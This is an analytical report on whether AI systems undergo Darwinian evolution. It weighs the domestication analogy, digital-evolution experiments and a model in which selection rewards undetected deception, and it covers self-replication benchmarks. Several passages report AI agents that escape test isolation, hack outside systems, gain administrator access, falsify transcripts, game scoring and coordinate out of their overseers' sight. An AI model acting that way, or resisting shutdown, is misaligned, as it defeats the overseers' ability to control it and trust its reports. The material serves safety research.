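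### The domestication analogy

That second argument comes from animal breeding. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry defines domestication as control over reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals mate, and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam and find their own mates.

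Dogs have been through many generations of selection, and most are friendly to people. Boudry attributes this to breeders selecting ruthlessly against aggression. A dog that attacks someone is usually killed, or at least not allowed to breed. Breeders have selected pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals, which in Boudry's view confirms that the outcome depends on what breeders want.

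Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is in the same position as dogs. Its evolution meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but developers and customers do the selecting, and they may well prefer docile and obedient systems. Tough competition does not change this, because how tough a contest is does not determine which traits win it. A dog show can have hundreds of losers without rewarding aggression. Boudry and Friederich apply the same reasoning to markets, with analogies from nuclear energy and aviation, two other technologies that can cause disasters.

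Boudry and Friederich accept that genes can be called selfish even in domesticated species. One could say, for example, that poodle genes have exploited a human weakness for fluffy dogs. The two consider this way of talking harmless, because a gene that spreads by making a dog fluffy does not make the dog selfish.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, cites the AI systems now on sale as evidence that domestication is working. Companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient, helpful systems, and the results can be annoyingly cautious and flattering. Heylighen also attributes the flattery to selection by users. But it is awkward evidence for Boudry's side, because few people would ask for it. Breeders get the traits they select for, which can differ from the traits they would want on reflection.

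Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AI systems "went feral", reproducing autonomously and without human supervision, selection would favour those best at staying alive and eliminating competitors. Such systems would resist attempts to reprogram them or switch them off. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether commercial competition already amounts to this kind of selection, or soon will.

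### Tierra and its parasites

In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw a similar distinction. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as in domestication. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, as when a domesticated species goes feral. In this report's terms, the first is human-controlled selection and the second is uncontrolled selection.

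Their example of what uncontrolled selection produces is Tierra, a computer world that the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990. It contained short programs that could copy themselves. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) describes how a program copied itself into a new part of the computer's memory, one instruction at a time, and both copies then reproduced. When the memory was full, the system deleted older programs. It also deleted those that generated the most errors, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

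Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs became parasites, which reproduced by using the copying instructions of other programs. This would be an advantage because a program that copies itself one instruction at a time finishes sooner if it is shorter, and a parasite can be shorter because it doesn't need its own copying instructions.

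Other programs soon evolved resistance to the parasites. Hyper-parasites then evolved that took over the parasites' share of processor time and used it to copy themselves. Social behaviour and cheating evolved too, according to *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021). Ray had not designed or rewarded any of these strategies, which spread because the programs that carried them left more copies.

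Tierra also provides the best argument for linking dangerous evolution to self-reproduction. According to *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021), self-reproduction is vital for digital organisms because without it the person running the simulation must design and carry out the selection. Evolutionary robotics, in which researchers breed robots or the software that steers them, works this way, so *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* classes it as artificial selection.

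This is true inside a simulation, where only the programmer can do the selecting. But outside a simulation, if ten million people each choose an AI system for their own reasons, their choices together form a selection criterion that nobody designed, even though no system has copied itself.

People can also set the selection criteria for programs that copy themselves. In Avida, a successor to Tierra, programs copy themselves but run faster if they can perform logical operations. Researchers can therefore steer the programs' evolution even though the programs do all their own reproducing.

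What happened in Tierra may not happen in ordinary software, because Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that programs would tolerate errors and evolve easily, which ordinary programs do not. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* also reports that in several artificial worlds, including Tierra, adaptive success rose for a while and then levelled off, perhaps because the environments were so small and uniform. Tierra is good evidence that uncontrolled selection can produce exploitation quickly, but weak evidence that it would produce anything powerful.

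Müller and his colleagues have two answers to this. The first is that an organism can do harm without being sophisticated. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. The second answer, also in the summary, is that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently would eventually divert what people need.

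The second answer is that evolving AI, unlike Tierra's programs, would not have to wait for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could predict which functions it needed to survive and replicate, then find suitable code and add it to itself.

### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Boudry answered them in an essay and a PNAS commentary, and they published a reply in July 2026.

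One objection from Müller and colleagues is that Boudry and Friederich assume a single breeder is in charge. Users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions of open-weight models and agent templates spread, which Müller and colleagues say resembles ecology more than husbandry. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for engagement or for getting past filters, and criminals may select for hacking skill.

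Boudry replies that plants and animals have usually had many breeders. Medieval crop varieties came from countless decisions by separate farmers, often without a conscious plan. If a criminal breeds a model for hacking, or a company breeds one to be addictive, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes. He adds that a variety of breeders should make AI systems less likely to all converge on one type, such as a selfish and domineering one, and notes that dog breeders have produced very different dogs.

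The point about variety holds only for traits on which breeders disagree. Suppose a hundred groups of users each prefer a different style of chatbot, but in every group the ratio of chatbots that are slightly harder to give up to their rivals grows by 5 percent each month. After 50 months, that ratio would be about 11.5 times as high. The chatbots would still differ in style, but most of them would be hard to give up.

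Every copy depends on somebody wanting it, so Boudry is right that this selection isn't blind the way it is in Tierra. But calling it breeding may suggest more control than anyone has. No user decides what the whole population will be like, and a company that dislikes the trend can't recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it.

### Judging by behaviour

Another objection, from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) in *Reply to Boudry*, is that breeders will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype" (their outward behaviour) because the inner workings will be too hard to understand. Tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

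In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and that it carries some risk, but he considers it normal. For thousands of years people bred dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genetics.

A dog breeder's ignorance does less harm, however, because each dog is a separate animal and a bad one hurts a few people at most. An AI company may run millions of copies of the same model. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. If people then use the model ten million times a day, the model will do it about a hundred times a day.

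Müller and colleagues add that deception would make behaviour a worse guide, and that AI systems already show it. Boudry thinks this deception is only apparent, but the distinction hardly matters to a breeder. If a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, for whatever reason, selecting models by those tests will not remove the bad behaviour.

He also argues that deceptive models do badly in practice, because companies retrain them and select against deception in later releases. That should reduce the kinds of deception that companies detect. Selection would not penalize the kinds they miss, and could even favor them if they made the model look better than it was.

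### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues also see a difference in the traits that people select. Farmers have bred for fur colour, milk and the size of maize plants, among other traits, none of which helps an organism escape the farmer. People will breed AI for greater cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". The reply adds that usefulness and controllability conflict.

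Their account of animal breeding seems incomplete. Breeders have selected directly for tameness, as Boudry's example of aggressive dogs shows, and according to the summary from Szathmáry's own institute, breeding has made domestic species easier to control. AI developers could likewise select for controllability alongside intelligence. Their success would depend partly on how strongly the two traits conflict and on whether developers can measure controllability as well as they measure performance.

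Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. Programmers have been improving chess programs for decades, and the programs now far outplay every human, but they are no harder to control than before. Like Zador and LeCun, he denies that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. In his view, somebody has to program such a drive, or it has to arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess program shows that great skill can exist without any drive to escape. It is less useful for judging whether skill makes escape easier, because it can only choose moves. An AI agent needs to run code and use accounts for ordinary work, and it would need the same skills to copy itself to an unmonitored computer. Selecting for these skills would weaken control even if it gave the agent no reason to escape, because a careless instruction or a malicious user could provide one.

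### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine breeding?

The clearest test of the terminology is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025 that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe as "edging closer" to uncontrolled evolution. It evolves coding agents, which use a language model to write and repair software. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The system picks one agent from an archive of earlier agents.
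2. A language model modifies that agent's code to create a new version.
3. The system runs the new version on standard tests to see whether it works and can do anything new.
4. The results largely determine whether an agent gets to produce further versions.

Modifying an agent is itself a coding task, so better coding agents may also be better at making their successors. Müller and colleagues emphasise this because the process improves both the agents and the means of improving them.

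Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so people still determine which agents count as good. In one test, SWE-bench, agents fix bugs in software. The other, Polyglot, is a collection of programming challenges. None of the agents reproduces in the wild. Boudry quotes a comparison that Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggested to him, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine is to Tierra as a corn breeder is to bacteria in a dish of antibiotics.

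Boudry's argument is stronger, because people set the criterion and can stop the process by ending the run. The system is also a counterexample to the idea that self-modification alone puts evolution beyond human control.

But a farmer examines the whole plant, whereas the two tests measure only coding. An agent that ignored an inconvenient instruction would lose nothing unless this lowered its score, and it would gain if doing so helped it solve more problems. People have chosen what the process rewards, but not the other traits that may come with a high score.

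### How near uncontrolled selection is

The two sides agree that uncontrolled selection among AI systems would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry objected that the virus's lineage had a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. In their reply, Müller and colleagues accept this difference but say they meant that people knew how such outbreaks could start and could have regulated the causes more strictly. They also cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves as evidence that uncontrolled selection could begin.

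A reader of Boudry's essay distinguishes wild animals from feral ones. Wolves are wild because people never controlled their breeding. Feral dogs descend from pets, and they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI systems that escaped would likewise start with the behavior their developers had given them.

How long that behavior lasted would depend on how it affected survival. A stray dog that approaches people may get fed, so friendliness can be an advantage. But among escaped AI agents, those that obeyed shutdown requests would disappear first, and those that refused would remain and copy themselves.

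### When AI systems design their successors

If AI systems come to design their own successors, developers will choose among the variants those systems supply, as breeders choose among the variants that nature supplies. Kenneth Harris modelled this situation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

In the model, a first program designs several possible successors, and each of them designs others, forming a tree that never ends. No program appears in the tree twice. Harris justifies this by pointing out that the number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits. Evolution in the model therefore never returns to an earlier program, whereas a mutation in DNA can reverse an earlier one.

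The amount of each program in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t).

- **yₘ(t)** is the amount of program m in generation t.
- **fₘ** is the program's fitness, which here means the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants.
- **Qₙₘ** is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor.

People decide how much each program reproduces (f), but the programs determine what their offspring are like (Q). Summing the equation over all programs shows that the total grows each generation by a factor equal to the average fitness, because the Q terms for each parent sum to 1.

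Success in the long run depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program n and let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows,

which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run. (The limit does not always exist, and Harris then uses upper and lower versions of it.)

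Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage has 4 units and B's has 1.5. A's lineage then stays at 4, while B's reaches 5.1 in the fourth generation and keeps growing. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B's descendants take over. Developers who judged programs only by present performance would have wrongly chosen A because its initial fitness was higher.

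### Why fitness need not rise

With exact copying, average fitness can only rise or stay the same, but in Harris's model it can fall for ever. The simplest example is a tree with no branches, in which each program designs exactly one successor and every successor is worse than the last. People can give the worse programs fewer resources, but they have no better ones to choose.

Harris shows that a condition called η-locking prevents this. Every program must have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only produces further copies of itself. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, f*, average fitness approaches f* and nearly all programs end up with fitness close to it.

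The proof compares two growth rates. Let the maximum fitness f* be 2 and η be 0.1. In each generation, an unlocked program with a fitness of 2 produces an average of at least 0.2 locked descendants and at most 1.8 unlocked ones. Locked copies with a fitness of 2 double every generation, and all their descendants stay locked. Over 50 generations, they gain on the unlocked programs by a factor of at least (2/1.8)⁵⁰, or about 194. Locked copies with low fitness fall behind in the same way.

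Under the weaker condition that every program has a chance of at least η of designing a successor no less fit than itself, the long-run growth factor is at least η × f*, but average fitness can rise and fall forever.

Locking keeps a gain once some program has achieved it, as the wheels that stay put do in Arthur's combination lock. Developers can lock in a gain by storing old versions and returning to them when a new one performs worse. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine probably has a similar effect. An endless decline is therefore unlikely while people keep good records and can tell that a new version is worse.

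### When deception adds to fitness

Rising fitness is good news only if fitness reflects what people really want. Harris considers programs with two separate features, capability c and a deception strategy d, whose contributions to fitness add up:

f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d).

Programs also pass capability and deception to their successors independently, so deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable ones. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the maximum sum of capability and the reward from deception. That sum is at its maximum only when both parts are, so selection maximises both.

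For example, if capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 3, the best honest program scores 10 and the best deceptive one scores 13. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the deceptive programs outnumber the honest ones by nearly 14 to 1 after ten generations, even though the programs' makers control every allocation of resources and do not want to be deceived.

The result holds only if deception is rewarded on balance, so it is compatible with Boudry's claim that companies select against deception. If evaluators catch and punish most deception, f_D is highest for a program that does not deceive, and selection favours honesty under the same mathematics. But if they catch only clumsy deception, f_D is highest for a program that deceives in ways they cannot detect.

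Harris tentatively advises basing reproduction on objective, automated tests rather than human judgement. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does this. Such tests give programs no reward for fooling a human judge, though Harris accepts that programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

High average fitness doesn't guarantee safety either. One bad program may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if nearly all the others are excellent. And if fitness has no upper limit, a few extremely fit programs can raise the average sharply even while a large share of the population repeatedly has very low fitness.

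Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to other programs or to people, and people do not adjust to them. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of old ones, both common among today's models. It seems safest to treat the theorems as showing what can happen when people control reproduction but not design, not as forecasts.

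### Where to draw the line

In Quillette, Boudry summarizes the alternative to premise 1: "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." This view distinguishes reproduction that people control from reproduction that they don't, whereas the original argument distinguishes systems that copy themselves from systems that don't. The two distinctions often divide cases differently.

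| Case | What makes the copies | What determines which variants spread | Whether people can stop the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Software that researchers run | Tests that people chose | Yes, by ending the run |
| Avida | The programs themselves | Copying speed, which researchers tie to useful tasks | Yes, by ending the run |
| Tierra | The programs themselves | Success at copying and avoiding deletion | Yes, by ending the run |
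| Open-weight model | Many separate users | The sum of their choices | Each user can stop only their own copying |
| Escaped AI agent | The agent itself | Finding computers and avoiding removal | Only by finding and removing the copies |

Tierra's programs reproduced themselves and evolved parasites, but Ray could have stopped them at any time. Open-weight models do not copy themselves, yet no single person or company could stop people from copying a popular one. A rule based only on self-copying would flag Tierra but not the open-weight model.

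Control is therefore the better dividing line, but it is harder to apply. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurements. They propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- its memories, instructions, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
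- something makes those inherited parts vary
- rewards, tests, markets or survival favour some variants over others
- it has access to such things as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

Self-copying is only one of the five, and an ordinary office agent that keeps notes, revises them and uses a browser might have the other four. The list therefore seems more useful for identifying systems that need watching than for showing when people have lost control of one.

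Control over copying also doesn't guarantee control over traits. The developers in Harris's model can refuse to copy any program, but they still breed deceptive ones if they cannot distinguish them from honest ones. Dog breeders can select against biting because they can see which dogs bite. AI developers likewise need some way to tell which programs they should refuse to copy, as well as the power to refuse.

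## Self-copying that nobody intended

The power to refuse a copy is of little use if nobody knows that copying is happening. Premise 2 rules this out by assuming that AI systems reproduce only when someone makes them. The premise could be wrong in three ways. Code that copies itself could appear by chance among code that doesn't. An AI agent could copy itself because doing so helped with a task. Or a piece of text could spread because people or agents kept passing it on, even though the model that wrote it was not copied.

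### Replicators from random code

Ray started Tierra with a program he had written to copy itself, and Avida also starts with a handmade ancestor. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether such a program could appear without anyone writing it. Their "primordial soup" held 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in the simple language they used. These included instructions to move a pointer along the string and to copy a byte from one place to another.

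In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes, ran it for a limited time and split it back into two programs. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners as they ran. The computer didn't score or reward them. But if a program happened to copy itself over its partner, two copies went back into the soup, and both could do the same in the next round. Seventeen such doublings would turn one program into 131,072.

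Self-copying programs took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. The team varied the conditions to find out where these programs came from:

| Conditions | Runs that ended in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, occasional mutations, 16,000 rounds | 40% |
| Random start, no mutations, fixed pattern of pairings, 16,000 rounds | About 50% |
| Random start, 128 rounds | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one handwritten replicator, 128 rounds | 22% |

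A replicator planted at the start took over about a fifth of short runs. Only 3 in 1,000 short runs without a planted replicator ended in a takeover, so at most roughly one random soup in 70 contained a replicator from the start. Replicators could also arise without mutations. The team concluded that they arose mainly because programs kept rewriting themselves and one another.

Members of the same Google group have since revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that can recognise a replicator before it spreads. To find the first replicator, they had to test an average of about 5 million programs when programs interacted and 29 million when the strings were completely random. But when they made half the bytes instructions, they found one replicator for every 450,000 random strings. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators,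 although replicators cannot take over the soup without it. In a language like this one, the first replicator can arise by chance alone if the strings have a suitable mix of bytes.

### What selection did next

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after replicators appear. They used 524,288 random 32-byte programs that ran on the instructions of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced with a random value.

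Unlike the earlier soup, this one had tasks. The researchers divided it into 32 regions and assigned each a formula for its programs to calculate. A program that calculated correctly was two to three times as likely to run with a partner as one that failed, but it still had to copy itself.

Over a million rounds, replicators reliably appeared and took over. The first to dominate copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell because they had no room for anything else. They were later replaced by programs that used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes, so the rest of the program could calculate, and the copying code was less likely to break when a byte changed.

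The compact copiers also won without tasks, but more slowly. When the researchers removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved their own copying loop. These results support Bourrat's claim that selection can improve heredity once there is a little of it.

In a minority of runs, programs only 32 bytes long evolved to behave differently during tests, though nobody had asked for that ability. The researchers had penalized slow calculation, so programs had an advantage if they stopped as soon as the answer was ready. But a program that always stopped there might never copy itself. The test happened to place a number, usually not zero, in a storage slot that always held zero when programs ran with a partner. Some programs evolved to check the slot and stop early only if the number wasn't zero.

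### From 32 bytes to 144 gigabytes

Replicators appeared by chance in these soups because they could be very short. Agüera y Arcas's team also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Both often took over a soup when the researchers inserted a copy, but neither arose by chance in billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string of that length would have about one chance in 10^60 of being the shorter replicator. Some of the bytes can probably vary, so the true odds are better, but evidently still too low. A 144-gigabyte model is about six billion times as long as the 25-byte replicator.

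The soups also make self-copying unusually easy. Every program gets processor time and can overwrite its neighbour, whereas an ordinary operating system stops programs from writing into one another's memory.

Longer code also tends to be fragile. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a 1,791-byte program that trains the next model. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, and every error stopped the offspring from reproducing. A harmless mutation appeared only after Hintze added comments, which the computer copies but never runs.

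Developers have already built large models, so these models don't need to assemble themselves from random bytes before they can be copied. For present-day AI, the more realistic accident is that a capable agent copies itself with an ordinary file-copying command while pursuing some other goal.

### Copying as a means to an end

If a company tells an agent to keep a website running whatever happens, the agent might install a second copy of itself on a backup server in case the first fails. Nobody would have asked for the copy, and the agent wouldn't need any desire to reproduce.

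There is no public evidence that an AI system has copied itself outside a test without anyone intending it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to 2025, found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously, although they were getting better at replication tasks that testers set them. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, partly because they struggled to get into new computers and keep their access.

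METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has collected 44 incidents of agents misbehaving. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes them as cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This list does not mention self-copying, though acting against users' intentions could include it.

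### The July 2026 incident

The clearest opportunity for unrequested copying came in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, but many had been unable to solve their assigned tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They gained the kind of access that the AI Security Institute had found difficult for earlier models to get.

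METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

As far as these accounts show, no model copied itself. OpenAI had launched all the agents on the board, and their number grew because the company started new batches and more agents discovered the board. In its technical report, OpenAI lists credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories among the things the agents took from Hugging Face, but no model weights. The agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and created administrator accounts on OpenAI's systems, which gave existing agents more access but did not create new agents.

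The agent that had started the board gave its research notes to a newer agent with the same assignment, which METR calls its successor. The successor then coordinated much of the work. OpenAI had launched both agents, so the successor was not a copy that the older agent had made.

A reader commenting on an essay by Boudry nevertheless described the agents' conduct as "functional self-preservation and replication strategies". "Self-preservation" has some basis, since the agents worked to keep their access. But "replication" confuses controlling more computers with making more agents. The agents may have had no use for copies, because OpenAI was already running many agents on similar tasks. The records are good but incomplete. METR says its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

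The agents' methods did reproduce. When one agent posted a technique that worked, others repeated it and built on it, and together they reached goals that none could have reached alone. Some variants also did better than others. For example, agents used the main message board far more than another that had appeared about five hours earlier. So there was heredity, variation and differential success within a few days. The process was still far from blind, because the agents reasoned about what to try next, much as engineers do.

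An idea could also spread without being useful. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn about this check. OpenAI had never switched it on, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

Agents also kept the habit of communicating after their messages were gone. OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt the affected software in early July, and agents soon set up new ones. The company found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. If training rewarded agents for results they got by communicating, the habit would have become part of the model's weights, and every later instance would have started with it.

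Premise 2 has therefore held so far for whole models outside tests. It does not rule out methods and habits passing from one agent to another through shared notes or training.

### Chatbot personas that users passed on

Text can also spread through people. To call that evolution, one has to separate selection from mere popularity, and *Cognition spaces* (2026) offers an equation for ideas and phrases that pass between people and language models:

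dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ Σⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of variant i, fᵢ is its fitness, f̄ is the average fitness, and Mᵢⱼ is the rate at which variant j turns into variant i. The first term is selection, and the other two are mutation into and out of variant i. As in the Price equation, the selection term is zero if all versions are equally catchy, so a text can fill the internet without selection among its versions. If people or models rewrite the text too heavily each time, M is large and the text is past the error threshold.

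In 2025, some users began to report that they had "awakened" a character in ChatGPT. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of possible cases, mostly on Reddit. The characters, which Lopez calls Spiral Personas, produced mystical writing about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Such cases were almost unknown before January 2025 and multiplied in April, mostly among GPT-4o users.

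Many users then helped the personas spread by posting "seeds", prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", records that allow a particular persona to resume in another conversation or model. One user wrote, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30 percent of cases led to a project of some kind, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

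The seeds provided some heredity. About half of the few that Lopez tried produced the right kind of persona, even on a newer version of ChatGPT. The seeds also varied, since users and their chatbots wrote and tested many different ones. But there is no measurement of whether some seeds spread further than others because of their content.

Much of the resemblance between personas may not have been inherited. Lopez notes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find other people posting what they thought were their own discoveries. If GPT-4o tended to write about spirals whenever a conversation turned mystical, two personas could be nearly identical without either descending from the other. GPT-4o started the great majority of cases, although other large models could keep a persona going. The timing also fits this explanation, because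 the phenomenon cooled noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, after users campaigned for its return. This is better evidence of selection by persistence than the seeds are, because the model stayed in use thanks to a trait, its ability to make people attached to it. But it is only one case, and the company could have refused.

Lopez calls the harmful personas parasites and thinks most of them began spreading by accident, not through a plan of their own. A commenter objected that the comparison leaves out what users believed. People who think they are helping a conscious being in trouble have an ordinary reason to post its messages, the commenter argued, and describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers would also leave out what those readers believe. Another commenter replied that a claim can spread equally well whether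 or not it is true. The first answered that we still need to explain why people passed on this text and not the hundreds of others they saw.

That answer seems right. Selection works the same way whether people copy something out of kindness or by mistake, but a theory of selection has to identify the traits that led to more copying. *Persona Parasitology* adds that a persona's apparent intentions are separate from the fitness of the pattern it belongs to. A persona could be consistently kind to its user and still be part of a pattern that spreads by isolating people from their friends.

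### Instructions that agents pass to one another

Agents can pass text on without a person in between. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put six agents to work on a shared programming project but instructed one of them to hold a certain belief and spread it by sending messages. The beliefs ranged from a deep concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Each agent kept a memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as infected if its final file clearly advocated the belief.

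Some infections changed what the agents did. In one run with the whale text, agents that had been writing code set up a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memories. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to a belief in AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models were immune. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

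The infectious texts came from a process that met all three of Lewontin's conditions. A language model rewrote a pool of candidate instructions over successive generations, and the researchers' program scored each candidate by how well it spread. But this was breeding, because the researchers chose contagiousness as the goal and their program selected for it. Among the agents, heredity was often weak. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, the belief usually stopped at the second agent, so the text had only one generation of descendants.

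The bred texts resembled one another, whatever their subject. They kept returning to consciousness, persistence and science fiction, and used words such as "resonance" and "echoes", much like the personas of 2025. The researchers suggest that models associate such language with ideas that spread. The models may instead have been trained on posts by the earlier personas. The new texts would then be distantly related to the old ones, whereas the researchers' explanation would make this another case of resemblance without descent.

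*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) borrows from epidemiology to separate three processes. In "accidental mutation", an agent starts misbehaving without a prompt from another agent. In contagion, other agents receive and adopt its plan. In recovery, an agent notices the problem and stops. "Mutation" here means the start of an outbreak, not a change that later copies inherit. The paper's main hypothesis is that agents may rarely invent a harmful shortcut but readily follow one presented to them as an established plan. The July incident fits this pattern, since METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

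How far such a plan spreads depends on how many agents receive it from each case and how likely each recipient is to adopt it. Suppose an agent sends the plan to 20 others before it recovers. If each recipient has a 4 percent chance of adopting it, each case leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. At 10 percent, each case leads to two on average, and the tenth round of transmission produces about a thousand new cases. Connecting each agent to more agents has the same effect as raising the chance of adoption, so an outbreak can become possible without any change in the models.

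This is contagion, and it becomes selection only if different versions of the plan spread at different rates and keep their differences as agents pass them on. New versions arise often because agents constantly reword messages. But this rewording could also erase a version's advantage after a few handovers, as in the equation when M is large.

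## Self-copying built or released on purpose

Someone who wants a self-copying AI system can supply the weights, the first computer, some money and an instruction to spread, whereas a system that copies itself by accident has to find the means itself. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that criminals and hacking groups with ties to governments have reasons to want such a system, and at least one company has tried to breed AI agents as an experiment. Premise 2 is consistent with this, because it is only the claim that AI systems do not reproduce unless someone makes them do so. If someone does, the reassurance depends on premise 3 or on the copies failing to evolve.

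### Tests in which AI systems copy themselves

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 20 groups of tests for the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself. They cover getting money and computers, obtaining a model's weights, installing a model on a new computer and staying there. In some, the agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud company.

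Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups. The scoring is generous because a task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in 7 percent of attempts has a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.93^10) of at least one success in ten.

The scores rose quickly and are now mainly of historical interest. The AI Security Institute reports that on 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were better at getting computers and money than at installing themselves and keeping their access. The tasks were also simplified and tested separately, and an agent with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13 percent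 of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-copying as one continuous task. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves and create a chain of replicas. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the group then tested 32 systems ten times each, and eleven copied themselves at least once.

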